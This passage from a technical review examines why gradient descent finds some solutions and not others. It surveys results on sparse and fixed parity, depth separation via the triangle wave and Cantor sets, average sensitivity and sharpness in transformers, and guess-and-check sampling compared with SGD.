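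In most of these runs, accuracy stayed near 50% for a long time and then rose abruptly. Barak and colleagues give several reasons to think the networks weren't searching at random until they got lucky, although the abrupt rise makes it look that way. In a million runs, none succeeded unusually early, as some lucky guesses would. Very wide networks didn't learn proportionally faster, although a random search would speed up if many units searched at once. Runs that began from the same weights took similar times even when they saw different examples. The networks weren't carrying out Gaussian elimination either, because some still learned the parity when 49% of the labels were flipped.

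Barak and colleagues attribute the success to a small bias in the gradient. Suppose four of 21 bits matter, and a single unit adds up all the bits with weight 1 and outputs the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. Suppose the loss rewards correlation between the output and the label. The gradient for bit i's weight then depends on how well a majority vote of all 21 bits correlates with the hidden parity times x_i. Multiplying by x_i cancels bit i if it is in the hidden subset, which leaves a parity of three bits, and otherwise adds it, which gives a parity of five. A majority vote correlates more with a parity of three bits than with one of five, so the gradient is about 0.0046 in size for the four relevant weights and 0.0008 for the other 17. This difference is present from the first step, but detecting it takes tens of thousands of examples.

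Training adds up many such small pushes. The relevant weights grow while accuracy stays flat, and accuracy rises once these weights exceed the irrelevant ones. Barak and colleagues could track this hidden progress by measuring how far the weights had moved from their starting values. For an idealised network, they proved that training spends almost all its time with an error rate of at least 49%.

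These results weaken one argument for the learnability explanation. The argument is that a network that has learned seven of the eight updates in the running-bit method does no better than chance, so gradient descent seems to have nothing to guide it towards the eighth. But on sparse parity, gradient descent made steady progress long before accuracy improved. A flat learning curve therefore does not show that a step-by-step solution is out of reach. Showing that would require evidence that the gradient itself contains no useful bias, which accuracy does not measure.

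Kou, Gu and colleagues (2024) later reached the limit in *Matching the Statistical Query Lower Bound for k-Sparse Parity Problems*. They proved that a network with one hidden layer of about 2^k units can learn k-sparse parity from about n^(k−1) examples, compared with n^(k+1) in the theorem of Barak and colleagues. The network is trained by sign gradient descent, which moves each weight by a fixed amount in the direction that reduces the loss and ignores gradients below a threshold. Each example counts as n queries per unit, one for each input weight, so for a fixed k the total is of order n^k, apart from logarithmic factors. No statistical query learner can do substantially better. However, the network's designer must know the size of the hidden subset, k, because each unit raises its sum to the power k.

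### What the proofs leave out

In the statistical query model, an adversary can choose whichever reply within the tolerance helps the learner least. Sampling noise and rounding errors aren't chosen to hinder the learner. Abbe and Sandon (2020), in *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning*, replaced the adversary with random noise. They proved that even then, gradient descent on the full data, with a polynomial number of steps and a network of polynomial size, can learn the parity of k randomly chosen bits out of n only if k stays fixed as n grows. Their bound weakens as the batch gets smaller, and it rules nothing out for batches of one example.

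Parity can't be proved hard for every network trained on one example at a time. Abbe and Sandon also constructed networks whose starting weights make such training carry out any efficient learning algorithm, including Gaussian elimination, which learns parity. The starting weights don't depend on the hidden subset, and the construction tolerates some noise. These networks are too contrived to use in practice, but because they exist, a valid hardness theorem has to restrict the network, the starting weights, the noise or the batch size.

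*Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness* (2026) points out that fairly narrow networks can express every parity, so full-batch gradient descent cannot learn, in a polynomial number of steps, every function that such networks can express. A proof like this, about a whole class of functions, guarantees only that some of them are hard to learn, and most of the others may still be easy.

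The classical argument's most important omission, for the choice between counting and the running bit, is that it does not apply to a single known parity. In the eight-bit example, the label depends on all eight bits. Only one parity does that, so |H| = 1 and the variance bound is G², which restricts nothing. A statistical query learner can also succeed without making any queries, by always giving that parity as its answer. For large subsets, the classical bound is the same for parities of 17 bits out of 20 as for parities of three, because there are 1,140 of each. *Learning to Think from Multiple Thinkers* (2026) accordingly describes parity as hard for statistical query learners only when both k and n − k grow with n.

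Yet in practice the full parity is no easier for ordinary networks than parities of fewer bits, as Shoshani and Shamir (2025) note in *Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks*. They proved that training can fail even on one fixed parity. Their network has one hidden layer and Gaussian (bell-curve) starting weights, and training adds random noise at every step. The gradient for a hidden unit depends on how well the parity correlates with the unit's pattern of switching on and off, which is a weighted majority vote. For random weights, the average squared correlation is below 6e^(−m/4), where m is the number of bits in the parity. The gradient is therefore tiny almost everywhere, so the added noise outweighs it and the weights change at random. With high probability, the trained network's correlation with the parity is less than e^(−m/18).

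This theorem answers the objection about fixed parities, but only within narrow limits. The stated probability of failure depends on the number of training steps, and with 1,000 steps the theorem guarantees nothing for parities of fewer than about 125 bits. In the experiments of Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues, training already failed at around 30 bits. Shoshani and Shamir's main theorem also assumes a loss that rewards only correlation. For the squared loss, they prove a similar result only for a network with a single unit. They conjecture that parity is hard for a much wider range of networks, but their proof does not cover deeper networks, transformers or ordinary training on random batches.

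The proof also depends on the starting weights being unequal. If all of a unit's weights are equal, its correlation with the full parity shrinks only as 1/√m, which is large enough for gradient descent to use. Abbe, Cornacchia and colleagues (2024) proved in *Learning High-Degree Parities* that a network with one hidden layer learns the full parity in a polynomial number of steps if its starting weights are random signs, +1 or −1, but does no better than guessing if they are Gaussian.

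Signs help because a unit with weights of +1 and −1 computes n minus twice the number of places where the input differs from its weights. Whether the number of differences is odd or even gives the parity of the input, after correcting for the number of negative weights. The output layer therefore only has to learn which counts correspond to odd parity. In one version of the proof, training changes only the output weights.

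This somewhat supports the assumption that gradient descent can easily find the counting solution if a network starts by weighing all the bits about equally. But the theorem is about fully connected networks, not transformers, and it allows only small departures from exact signs, which must shrink as 1/n.

### Hard functions and hard algorithms

All these theorems are about how hard a function is for gradient descent to learn, whereas the learnability explanation depends on whether a step-by-step algorithm is harder for gradient descent to find than a parallel one for the same function.

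The variance bound applies equally to counting and to keeping a running bit, because it holds for a network of any depth and depends on the target only through its labels. Suppose the label is the parity of ten hidden bits out of 20. Both solutions give the same answer on every input, so they have the same loss. To learn either one from final answers alone, training has to find the ten positions among 184,756 possible sets, and at any given setting of the weights the gradient is the same whichever solution one hopes to reach.

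Many of the experiments on parity are about how hard it is to find a parallel solution. The networks that failed at 30 bits in the work of Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues had a single hidden layer. A random subset of 30 bits contains about 15, and one hidden layer can't carry out 15 updates in sequence, so the solution that training failed to find was a parallel one. The one-hidden-layer networks that succeeded in the experiments of Barak and colleagues found parallel solutions for the same reason.

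Extra layers don't remove the difficulty. *Transformers Provably Learn to Internalize Chain-of-Thought* (2026) considers a transformer with log₂ k layers, enough to combine the k hidden bits in pairs. If the hidden bits make up a fixed fraction of the input, no iterative training method that sees only final answers can beat chance with a polynomial number of examples and noisy gradient queries. The transformer does learn the parity when training also supervises the intermediate steps.

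Gradient descent's trouble with parity therefore doesn't show that it has trouble with sequential algorithms. Most of the proofs depend on the hidden subset, which is equally hard to find whether the network then counts the bits or goes through them one at a time. The fixed-parity theorem doesn't need a hidden subset, but it concerns a network with one hidden layer, so there too the solution that training misses is parallel.

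The proofs support a more general premise of the learnability explanation, which is that a function can take little computation to run and still be very hard to find. Once the ten relevant bits are known, computing their parity takes about ten operations. A preference for functions that run quickly doesn't explain why training fails on such a function, but the shortage of information in the gradient does.

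Comparing the two algorithms requires removing the search for the subset, as in the eight-bit example, where the parity includes every bit. The classical bound then rules nothing out, so any result has to come from the details of the network and its starting weights. The theorem of Abbe and colleagues is such a result, since it keeps the function and the network fixed and changes only the starting weights. But a network with a single hidden layer is too shallow to compute a running bit, so the theorem only separates starting weights that lead to counting from those that lead to no solution. A theorem that directly supported the learnability explanation would need a network deep enough for both solutions, and would have to show that training from typical starting weights reaches the count much more often than the running bit.

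## Proofs that deep networks learn only what shallow ones can partly approximate

Most proofs that parity is hard to learn rely on a large set of candidate functions that the learner cannot tell apart. Other proofs need only one target function and tie failure to depth. *The Connection Between Approximation, Depth Separation and Learnability in Neural Networks* (Malach, Yehudai and colleagues, 2021) proves that, under certain conditions, gradient descent on a deep network fails to learn a target function if no three-layer network (two hidden layers and an output layer) can approximate it even slightly better than a trivial guess.

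### The triangle wave

The standard example of a function that needs depth comes from *Benefits of depth in neural networks* (Telgarsky, 2016). It is built from a function T(x) that rises in a straight line from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = ½, then falls in a straight line back to 0 at x = 1. Applying T to its own output gives two peaks, because T(x) passes through every value between 0 and 1 once on the way up and once on the way down. Each further application doubles the number of peaks. A hidden layer of two ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise, can compute T once. Thirty such layers, with 60 units in all, therefore produce a wave with over 500 million peaks.

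Adding units to a single layer is far less effective than adding layers, since each unit adds at most one bend. A network with one hidden layer would need over a billion units to draw the same wave. Telgarsky's *Representation Benefits of Deep Feedforward Networks* (2015) shows that l layers of m ReLU units produce at most (2m)^l straight pieces.

Malach and colleagues turn the wave into a classification problem by labeling inputs +1 where the wave is high and −1 where it is low. After 30 applications, the interval from 0 to 1 has about a billion stripes with alternating labels. A network with three layers of 100 units can produce at most eight million straight pieces. Each piece can cross zero at most once, so the output's sign is constant over at most 16 million stretches. These stretches average more than 60 stripes, about half of which have the wrong label, so the network is right on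 at most about 51% of inputs.

*Weak approximation* makes this kind of failure precise. Malach and colleagues use the hinge loss, max(1 − yŷ, 0), where y is the label and ŷ the network's output. A network that always outputs 0 has a loss of 1. A class of networks weakly approximates a series of targets f₁, f₂, … if, for some polynomial p, it can reach a loss of at most 1 − 1/p(n) on every fₙ. This requirement is weak. With p(n) = n² and n = 30, a network only has to get its loss about 0.1% below 1. Yet even networks of polynomial width with √n layers don't weakly approximate the triangle wave with n doublings. For n = 100, a network with ten layers of 100 units lowers the loss from 1 by less than 0.0001.

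### Why the gradient vanishes

The theorem assumes that inputs are uniformly distributed over a d-dimensional cube, with d fixed. Let α(n) be a function that grows faster than any polynomial. Suppose that no three-layer ReLU network with up to 2d·α(n)^d units per layer gets its loss below 1 − 1/α(n). Then gradient descent on a network of any depth, with polynomially many weights and steps, lowers the loss by at most a polynomial divided by α(n), which approaches zero as n grows.

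Near the starting weights, a small change to the weights must also change the output only a little, and the effect of each weight on the output must vary smoothly with the input. Xavier initialisation, a common way of scaling random starting weights to the width of each layer, meets both conditions with high probability if the network is wide enough for its depth.

As in the parity proofs, the gradient for a weight depends on how well that weight's effect on the output correlates with the labels. Because the effect is a smooth function of the input, a three-layer network can roughly copy it by dividing the cube into small cells and using 2d units per cell to output approximately the right value there. If the effect correlated with the labels, the copy would too, making it a shallow network that weakly approximates the target. The theorem assumes that no such network exists, so every entry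 of the gradient must be tiny. A gradient step then barely changes the weights, and the same argument applies to the new weights.

On the triangle wave, nudging a weight therefore changes the output by nearly the same amount on two neighbouring stripes, which reduces the error on one stripe and increases it about as much on the other.

The number of cells limits what we can learn from the theorem about realistic networks. With two inputs and α = 1,000, the shallow network may have four million units per layer. With 20 inputs and α of only 10, it may have 4 × 10²¹, and a network that size can at least partly approximate all but very few targets. Malach and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem applies only to targets whose steepness is exponential in d. Their proof also requires smooth activation functions, which excludes ReLU in the deep network, though they expect they could extend it.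 The proof covers exact gradients and, with further assumptions, gradients with random noise, but not training on one example at a time.

Gradient descent may not be the only obstacle to learning the triangle wave. *Deep Neural Variation Spaces* (2026) measures a network by the size of its weights instead of its number of units. By that measure, the network needed to compute the wave grows exponentially with the number of times T is applied, at any depth. Smaller weights destroy the wave. For example, if each of ten applications computes T at a sixth of its height, the result is a single peak less than 1/100,000 high. Networks that compute the wave may therefore occupy very little of parameter space. If so, the volume explanation would also predict that training fails to find them.

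### The same function with different data

The theorem grew out of a conjecture in *Is Deeper Better only when Shallow is Good?* (Malach and Shalev-Shwartz, 2019). The paper studied fractals such as the Cantor set, which is built by removing the middle third of a line, then the middle third of each remaining piece, and so on. Points that survive n rounds get the label +1, and points in the gaps get −1. A deep network can label all the points with few units because each block of layers folds the remaining pieces onto each other and treats them as one.

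How well a shallow network does depends on which gaps the negative examples come from. Suppose there are five rounds, and half of all examples are negative. If the negative examples are spread evenly over the rounds, a network that recognises only the first gap is right 60% of the time, one that also recognises the second round's gaps is right 70% of the time, and so on. If all the negative examples come from the fifth round, recognising the gaps from the first four rounds does not raise accuracy above 50%.

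In the second case, the gradient does not help a deep network either if there are enough rounds. For a five-layer network with 100 units per layer, the theorem in the 2019 paper implies that 43 rounds are enough to make the starting gradient exactly zero with 99% probability. The pieces left after 42 rounds cover so little of the line that almost certainly none of the network's bends falls inside one, so the network's output is straight across each piece. The final gap lies in the middle of a piece, with positive examples equally far away on both sides, so tilting or shifting the output does not help separate the gap from those examples.

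Malach and Shalev-Shwartz also trained networks on a two-dimensional Cantor set with five rounds, using 50,000 examples and a million updates. With negative examples spread evenly, wide five-layer networks reached almost zero error and did better than shallower ones. Accuracy fell sharply as the negative examples moved to later rounds. The same effect appeared on two other fractals. It did not appear with wide networks on a fourth, the Sierpinski triangle, which Malach and Shalev-Shwartz suggest was an easy problem overall.

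These experiments help test the speed explanation because they hold constant the amount of computation needed to run a correct solution. The same network labels every point correctly in both versions of the problem, and only the locations of the examples differ. A preference for less computation therefore does not explain why training would succeed on one version and fail on the other. However, the experiments measured whether training succeeded, not which of two correct solutions it produced.

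The general conjecture is that any gradient-based training of a deep network will fail if the network can represent the target but the error of shallow networks is exponentially close to one half. The 2021 theorem proves a version of this for gradient descent and three-layer networks.

### How this could look like a speed preference

Researchers who study the internals of trained networks mostly choose networks that have learned their task. If the conjecture is right, then for each of those tasks some shallow network does at least slightly better than a trivial guess. Tasks on which only deep networks can beat a trivial guess would be missing from the sample, because training on them fails. Someone who surveyed the successful networks might conclude that training favours shallow, fast computation, even though running time played no part in the selection.

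The triangle wave helps distinguish the two accounts. A preference for less total computation would favour the deep solution, which needs 60 units, while a network with one hidden layer needs over a billion. A preference for low serial depth might disfavour the deep solution, but it would not explain why the gradient is close to zero in every direction.

Like the parity proofs, the theorem concerns which functions a deep network can learn, not which algorithm the trained network uses to compute them. It therefore does not rule out a network that starts with a shallow approximation and ends with a step-by-step solution.

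The theorem does not explain why parity is hard to learn either. A two-layer network can compute the parity of any subset of the input bits exactly by counting the ones, yet gradient descent still struggles to learn it. Being partly approximable by a shallow network may therefore be necessary for learning, but it is not sufficient. Malach and colleagues deal with parity in a separate theorem about statistical query learners, in which weighted sums of a fixed list of features replace the shallow networks.

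They also conjecture that statistical query learners cannot learn any rich class of functions that two-layer networks of polynomial width fail to approximate. As an example, they give a class that three-layer networks can represent but two-layer networks mostly cannot weakly approximate, and prove that no efficient statistical query learner can learn it. But as with parity, the proof relies on a hidden subset of the inputs, so the example does not show that the lack of a shallow approximation causes the failure.

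### Learning that starts from a foothold

Depth does help gradient descent on some targets. Safran and Lee (2021), in *Optimization-Based Separations for Neural Networks*, showed this for a function that is 1 inside a ball and 0 outside it. Their stronger network has one hidden layer, whose random weights stay fixed, and an output unit that clips its result to between 0 and 1. Gradient descent on the output weights reaches any desired accuracy with a number of units, examples and steps polynomial in the input dimension d. Without the clipping, a network with one hidden layer needs exponential width, on some distribution of inputs, to get its squared error below a constant divided by d⁴.

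This is consistent with the theorem of Malach and colleagues, because, as Safran and Lee note, a shallow network of polynomial width can approximate the ball to any fixed accuracy on a bounded region. The extra non-linearity is needed only to remove the remaining error.

*Depth Separation in Norm-Bounded Infinite-Width Neural Networks* (Parkinson, Ongie et al., 2024) compares how many examples networks of different depths need to learn a rapidly oscillating function of the inner product of two d-dimensional vectors. Three-layer networks need a number that grows at most as d¹⁵, while two-layer networks need exponentially many. But the proof assumes that the learner is given a network that fits the data with nearly the smallest possible weights. Parkinson and colleagues leave open whether gradient descent would find such a network, so their result cannot contradict a theorem about what gradient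 descent finds.

Hierarchical targets show most clearly how training can build on a partial fit. Ren, Wang and Lee (2026), in *Algorithmic Separation between Constant-Depth and Logarithmic-Depth Neural Networks*, use sums of products of bits, again written as +1 or −1. For eight bits, one such target has three levels:

| Level | Terms |
|---|---|
| 1 | x₁x₂ + x₃x₄ + x₅x₆ + x₇x₈ |
| 2 | x₁x₂x₃x₄ + x₅x₆x₇x₈ |
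| 3 | x₁x₂x₃x₄x₅x₆x₇x₈ |

The target weights the levels so that each contributes a third of the variance. The first layer can learn the products of pairs because each correlates with the target on its own. The second layer multiplies these to get products of four bits, and the third multiplies those to get the parity of all eight. With d bits, the first level contributes 1/log₂ d of the variance, or a tenth for 1,024 bits, which is much more than the theorem of Malach and colleagues requires. If the target contained only the third level, the products of pairs would not correlate with it, and the first layer could not learn them this way.

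Ren, Wang and Lee prove that a network of logarithmic depth learns these targets efficiently, while networks of constant depth cannot even approximate them well. The result about constant depth applies only to networks with smooth activation functions and limited weights. A two-layer ReLU network with larger weights could represent the targets exactly, because it could compute every product by counting. The learning result relies on an unusual training method that fits one layer at a time and one weight at a time. It is an open question whether ordinary training of all layers together would succeed.

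*Provable Learning of Random Hierarchy Models and Hierarchical Shallow-to-Deep Chaining* (Ren, Dandi and colleagues, 2026) proves a similar result for strings that a grammar generates by repeatedly expanding each symbol into several others. It gives three conditions, presented as sufficient but not necessary, under which training layer by layer works. The first is that the output correlates with the lower-level parts of the target, so the early layers can start learning before the later ones have learned anything.

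A shallow approximation can get worse as the hierarchy gets deeper. Suppose a function takes the majority of three bits, then the majority of three such majorities, and so on. A weighted sum of the inputs captures three quarters of the variance of one majority, but only (¾)¹⁰, or 5.6%, after ten levels, when there are 59,049 inputs. This share falls exponentially with depth but only polynomially with the number of inputs, so the sum still counts as a weak approximation. If parities replace the majorities, a weighted sum captures none of the variance at any depth.

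In *Noise Sensitivity and Learning Lower Bounds for Hierarchical Functions*, Li and Mossel (2025) prove that this exponential decline is typical of trees of non-linear functions on separate inputs. They also derive lower bounds on the complexity of learning such trees by noisy gradient descent. At logarithmic depth, the bound is super-polynomial if the component functions are uncorrelated with linear ones, as parity is, but only polynomial otherwise, which does not rule out efficient learning.

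These results show that gradient-based training can reach solutions much deeper than the initial foothold, but a solution of logarithmic depth is still a parallel one. According to *Deep Networks Learn Deep Hierarchical Models* (Daniely, 2026), circuits of logarithmic depth can compute all the models that earlier work had proved learnable by deep learning algorithms. Daniely proves that training residual networks layer by layer can also learn some models that require polynomial depth. The training data in that setting include labels for the simpler functions from which the harder ones are built, so the network has a foothold at every level.

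## Measurements of parameter space: how common and how fragile each solution is

In the proofs about parity and depth, training fails because of the gradient. The volume explanation depends instead on the share of all weight settings that computes each function.

Some functions take up more of parameter space than others, even for a single unit. Suppose the unit receives two bits, written as +1 and −1, and outputs the sign of w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b, with w₁, w₂ and b drawn uniformly between −1 and 1. In 1/12 of draws it outputs +1 for every input, in another 1/12 it copies the first bit, and in 1/16 it outputs +1 only when both bits are +1. It never computes their parity, which needs a hidden layer. Larger networks can express parity, but researchers have to prove or measure how rare it is in them.

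### Average sensitivity

Much of the work on transformers sorts functions by their *average sensitivity*. A function's sensitivity at a string of n bits is the number of single-bit flips that change its output, and its average sensitivity is the mean over all 2ⁿ strings. Parity has an average sensitivity of n because every flip changes it. A function that returns the first bit has an average sensitivity of 1 because only flipping that bit changes the output. A single flip changes a majority vote only when the string is almost evenly split, and the average sensitivity of majority grows as √n.

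| Function of 25 bits | Average sensitivity | Sensitivity of individual strings |
|---|---|---|
| Parity | 25 | 25 for every string |
| Majority | 4.0 | 13 for 31% of strings, 0 for the rest |
| Parity of three fixed bits | 3 | 3 for every string |
| First bit | 1 | 1 for every string |

These numbers belong to the function and are the same whatever method a network uses to compute it.

### Why a parity solution is fragile

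When attention weighs n positions about equally, flipping one bit changes the average only in proportion to 1/n. For parity, this small change has to reverse the output, so the network must magnify it. Large weights can do this, and so can layer normalisation, a standard step that takes the list of numbers at each position, subtracts their mean and divides by their standard deviation. Dividing by a standard deviation of 0.01, for example, magnifies differences a hundredfold.

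Hahn and Rofin (2024), in *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?*, proved a lower bound on the magnification a function requires. The average squared magnification, multiplied by a constant that grows with the size of the weights, must be at least about as_n/√(n log n), where as_n is the function's average sensitivity on strings of length n. For parity, this bound grows almost as fast as √n, so longer strings need larger weights or more magnification. For majority and the first bit, it does not grow.

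A network that depends on a tiny standard deviation is fragile, because almost any small change to the weights makes the standard deviation larger and so removes the magnification. To measure this, Hahn and Rofin use the *sharpness* of a solution,

E[(T_{θ+Δ}(x) − T_θ(x))²].

Here T_θ(x) is the output on string x with weights θ, Δ is a random change of a fixed small size, and E averages over strings and changes. For a transformer that outputs +1 or −1 and is wide compared with its number of layers, they proved that on long enough strings the sharpness is at least about as_n/n, minus a term that shrinks exponentially with the width. For parity, as_n/n is 1, which is also the squared error of a network that outputs 0 for every string, so by this measure the disturbed network is no better than one that ignores its input. For majority and the first bit, as_n/n falls towards zero, so the theorem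 sets no minimum.

The theorem holds for arbitrarily small weight changes, but the strings may have to be very long, and it does not give the length. Hahn and Rofin therefore trained transformers on strings of 4 to 30 bits, with ten runs for each function and length, and added random noise to the trained weights to measure sharpness. For parity, sharpness rose steadily with length. For the other three functions (majority, the first bit, and the mean of the bits), it was orders of magnitude lower and hardly rose. In runs on 25-bit parity, sharpness jumped when the loss fell to zero.

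These measurements include only runs that learned the function, since Hahn and Rofin discarded the others. Gradient descent can therefore reach sharp minima, at least on short strings. The theorem describes the landscape around a solution but, as they point out, not how training moves through it.

Hahn and Rofin also tested how sharpness relates to what transformers learn from incomplete data. They created random functions of ten bits and trained transformers on 128, 256 or 512 of the 1,024 possible strings. The trained transformers' answers on all 1,024 strings formed functions with lower average sensitivity than the original ones. New transformers that learned these functions in full also had lower sharpness than transformers that learned the original functions in full. So when several functions fit the training data, training tends to produce a less sensitive one.

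A scratchpad removes the effect because, if the network writes down the running parity after each bit, the next symbol depends only on the previous symbol and the next bit, giving it a sensitivity of 2 at any length. Hahn and Rofin proved that for any finite automaton the sensitivity of each step stays below a constant. In their experiment on parity, sharpness stayed low even at lengths of around 300. Earlier explanations of why scratchpads help focused on the extra serial depth. On this account, they also help because each pass through the network computes a much less sensitive function.

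The theorem holds the number of layers fixed while the strings grow, so every single-pass solution it covers is parallel. On long strings, the parallel solution to parity is therefore fragile, while the step-by-step solution, spread over many passes, is robust. This counts against the view that parallel solutions are common because they are robust. But the theorem doesn't cover networks with enough layers to keep a running bit in a single pass, so it doesn't show which solution is more robust there.

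### From rare to unlearnable

Average sensitivity doesn't show how sensitivity is distributed across strings. Majority has a higher average sensitivity than the first-bit function, but for most strings no single bit flip changes the majority, whereas flipping the first bit always changes the first-bit function's output. Kövér, Butoi and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions*, therefore study the whole *sensitivity profile*, the number of strings at each level of sensitivity.

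In practice, layer normalisation adds a small constant to the variance to avoid dividing by zero, which also caps the magnification. Kövér and colleagues show that with this cap, no fixed setting of the weights can compute any non-constant function on arbitrarily long strings, if the output must always stay some minimum distance from zero. Their main theorem removes the constant. Draw the weights of a transformer with width D and L layers at random from a bounded region. With probability 1, at every sufficiently large length N, the function it computes has at least

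N^((D−1)/(2L) − 5)

strings with a sensitivity of zero.

Parity has no such strings, so the settings that compute it at all lengths have *measure zero*, meaning they take up no volume, as a line takes up no area in a square. Majority has exponentially many such strings, so the theorem does not exclude it. The number of insensitive functions does not fully explain the result. A function whose outputs are each chosen by coin toss has only about a 63% chance of having any string of sensitivity zero for large N, compared with 100% for the random transformer.

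Kövér and colleagues conclude that functions without such strings are "provably unlearnable", but transformers have learned some of them. The first bit and the parity of any fixed set of bits both lack such strings. In Kövér and colleagues' own experiments, every transformer trained on the first bit of 100-bit strings learned it perfectly. In experiments by Barak and colleagues, small transformers learned parities of a few hidden bits. The first bit and full parity both have measure zero, so measure zero cannot explain why training succeeds on the first bit and fails on full parity.

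Kövér and colleagues answer that their theorem concerns very long strings, and that the necessary length may exceed any used in practice. For a transformer with 12 layers and a width of 768, the size of the smallest GPT-2, their formula gives about N²⁷ strings of sensitivity zero. At a length of 100 that is 10⁵⁴, far more than the roughly 10³⁰ strings of that length. The guarantee therefore cannot hold for such a network until the strings are over 200 bits long, and they may need to be much longer.

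If some setting of the weights computes a function on all strings of 100 bits with a little margin, then so do all settings close enough to it, because the output changes continuously with the weights. So at any single length, those settings have a positive volume, though perhaps a very small one. The volume is zero in the theorem only because one setting must be right at every length.

Gradient descent from random starting weights can also converge to weights that a random draw would almost never produce. For a network with one weight w and the loss (w − 3)², a random draw almost never gives w = 3, yet gradient descent approaches it from any starting point. Kövér and colleagues argue instead from Bayesian inference that if a learner starts with a probability distribution over weight settings and updates it on data, any set of settings that starts with zero probability stays at zero. They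 acknowledge that training is not exactly Bayesian inference. Even for a Bayesian learner, the argument rules out only a network that is right at all lengths. It therefore concerns generalising to longer strings and does not rule out learning the function at the lengths in the training data.

The bias toward low sensitivity is well supported. Kövér and colleagues drew thousands of random transformers with 2 to 6 layers, using four common initialization methods, and with each method most 100-bit strings had a sensitivity at or near zero. In their training runs, all the transformers trained on majority learned it perfectly, while those trained on parity failed. A transformer can compute either function by counting the ones and applying one operation to the count, and it runs all its layers in both cases, so the amount of computation does little to explain the difference. Sensitivity could explain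 it, but so could learnability, because gradient descent gets very little information from parity.

### Sharpness and errors on new data

In *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers*, Lintilhac and Shaikh (2026) try to use sharpness to predict how well a transformer does on unseen strings. Any function of bits is a weighted sum of parities. They describe the function by its sparsity, the number of parities with non-zero weight, and its degree, the number of bits in the largest of those parities. The majority of three bits, for example, has sparsity 4 and degree 3.

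The proof starts with a transformer whose weights are set by hand so that it computes each parity in the sum by counting, which is an exact parallel solution. The sharpness of this solution is at most on the order of the sparsity times the cube of the degree, so doubling the number of bits in a parity can make this upper bound eight times as high. PAC-Bayes theory, a standard technique, then gives an upper bound on the error on new data, based on the size of the weights and how much the training loss rises when noise is added to them.

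The resulting limit applies to any network that fits the data with weights no larger and a minimum no sharper than those of the handmade network. In experiments with degrees from 1 to 5, trained networks easily met this condition, with sharpness and weight size both about a hundred times lower. The gap between training and test error grew faster than linearly with degree, as predicted. Networks took many times longer to learn functions of degree 5 than simpler ones, and Lintilhac and Shaikh could not get any to converge on functions of higher degree.

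For parity, Lintilhac and Shaikh derive an upper limit on error that grows exponentially with input length if the network answers in one pass, but only linearly if it writes out intermediate steps, because each step is then a parity of two bits. This agrees with Hahn and Rofin's account of the scratchpad, but it is weaker evidence than it looks, because a high upper limit does not show that the actual error is high. The limits are also loose. In one example with 20-bit strings, a version based on proof alone needs about two billion training examples to give a useful limit, although only about a million such strings exist. A version that replaces part of the proof with measurements needs 8,192. Lintilhac and Shaikh also assume a learner that finds flat solutions with small weights, and do not prove that gradient descent does this.

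### Finding weights without gradients

If volume explains what training finds, then random sampling should find similar solutions to gradient descent. Researchers test this with *guess and check*, drawing random weights until a setting fits the training data. The procedure is very slow, since random answers would match 16 yes-or-no labels once in 65,536 tries, and 32 labels once in about four billion.

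*Loss Landscapes Are All You Need* (Chiang et al., 2023) uses guess and check to argue that parameter settings that do well on new data occupy much more volume than settings that do badly. In its experiments, networks found by guess and check did about as well as networks trained by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which is gradient descent on small random batches of data.

Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, traced this result to the starting weights. Chiang and colleagues had drawn each weight uniformly between −1 and 1. Such large weights produce large outputs, so the loss is close to zero as soon as every label is right, and SGD practically stops there. Peleg and Hein trained 2,000 small networks to tell handwritten zeros from sevens, using 16 examples. With the original starting weights, SGD averaged 83.6% accuracy on new images and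 guess and check averaged 82.8%. When they scaled the starting weights to the width of each layer, as is usual, SGD's accuracy rose to 96.3%. The scale makes no difference to guess and check in these networks, because it changes the size of the outputs but not which one is larger.

SGD was thus finding solutions that are unusual among those that fit the training examples. Peleg and Hein confirmed this by starting SGD at settings found by guess and check, which already fit all the examples. Further training improved accuracy on new images in almost every case.

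They then varied the size of the networks. Making the networks wider helped SGD but left guess and check mostly unchanged, so they attribute the benefit of width to SGD. Adding layers made guess and check worse, and made SGD worse or left it unchanged, so they attribute the harm of depth to the architecture. They used very small training sets throughout and do not claim that depth is harmful in general.

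Other evidence on depth points the opposite way. Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?*, studied the simpler problem of reconstructing a table of numbers from a few weighted sums of its entries. The table has a simple structure, such as every row being a multiple of the same row, and the model represents it as a product of weight matrices. They proved that as the matrices get wider, guess and check becomes no better than a random draw that ignores the data. In a very wide model, the entries of the product behave like independent random numbers, so matching the known sums gives no information about the rest of the table. Earlier work had proved that gradient descent from small starting weights recovers the table in one such case. Alexander and colleagues describe the two results together as the first proof that a network can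 need gradient descent to generalise.

With more layers, guess and check improves until it is nearly perfect. A product of many random matrices almost always has rows that are close to multiples of one row, so the architecture already makes the right kind of table likely. The two theorems make different assumptions about the random weights, and the one about depth applies only to networks without non-linear functions, but together they show that whether guess and check works well can depend on the shape of the network.

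Besides guess and check, the case for volume draws on *Is SGD a Bayesian Sampler? Well, Almost* (Mingard et al., 2021), which compared SGD with Bayesian sampling. Bayesian sampling picks each solution that fits the data with probability proportional to its volume. The paper argued that the two methods behave similarly and that the optimiser is not the main source of a network's preferences. Peleg and Hein object that the approximation behind this comparison requires infinitely wide networks.

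Teney and colleagues studied what networks compute before training. They drew random weights, evaluated each network on a grid of inputs, and measured how rapidly the output varied and how well it could be compressed. Networks with ReLU units almost always computed simple functions, at any depth and with weights of any size. With sine or tanh units, the functions became much more complex with larger weights or more layers. Residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output, tended to make the functions simpler, while width made no difference. Untrained GPT-2 networks also produced fairly repetitive text, and how repetitive it was depended on the type of unit.

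These preferences carried over to training. On a task that depends on the remainder after dividing a sum, ReLU networks could fit all the training data but did well on new data only in the easiest version. Some networks with other units also solved the harder versions, after Teney and colleagues tuned the scale of the inputs to each unit. Replacing ReLU with sine changes neither the number of layers nor the number of units, so a preference for less computation would not predict such a large effect. Teney and colleagues also started gradient descent at complex functions in architectures that favour simple ones, and it did not end at complex functions.

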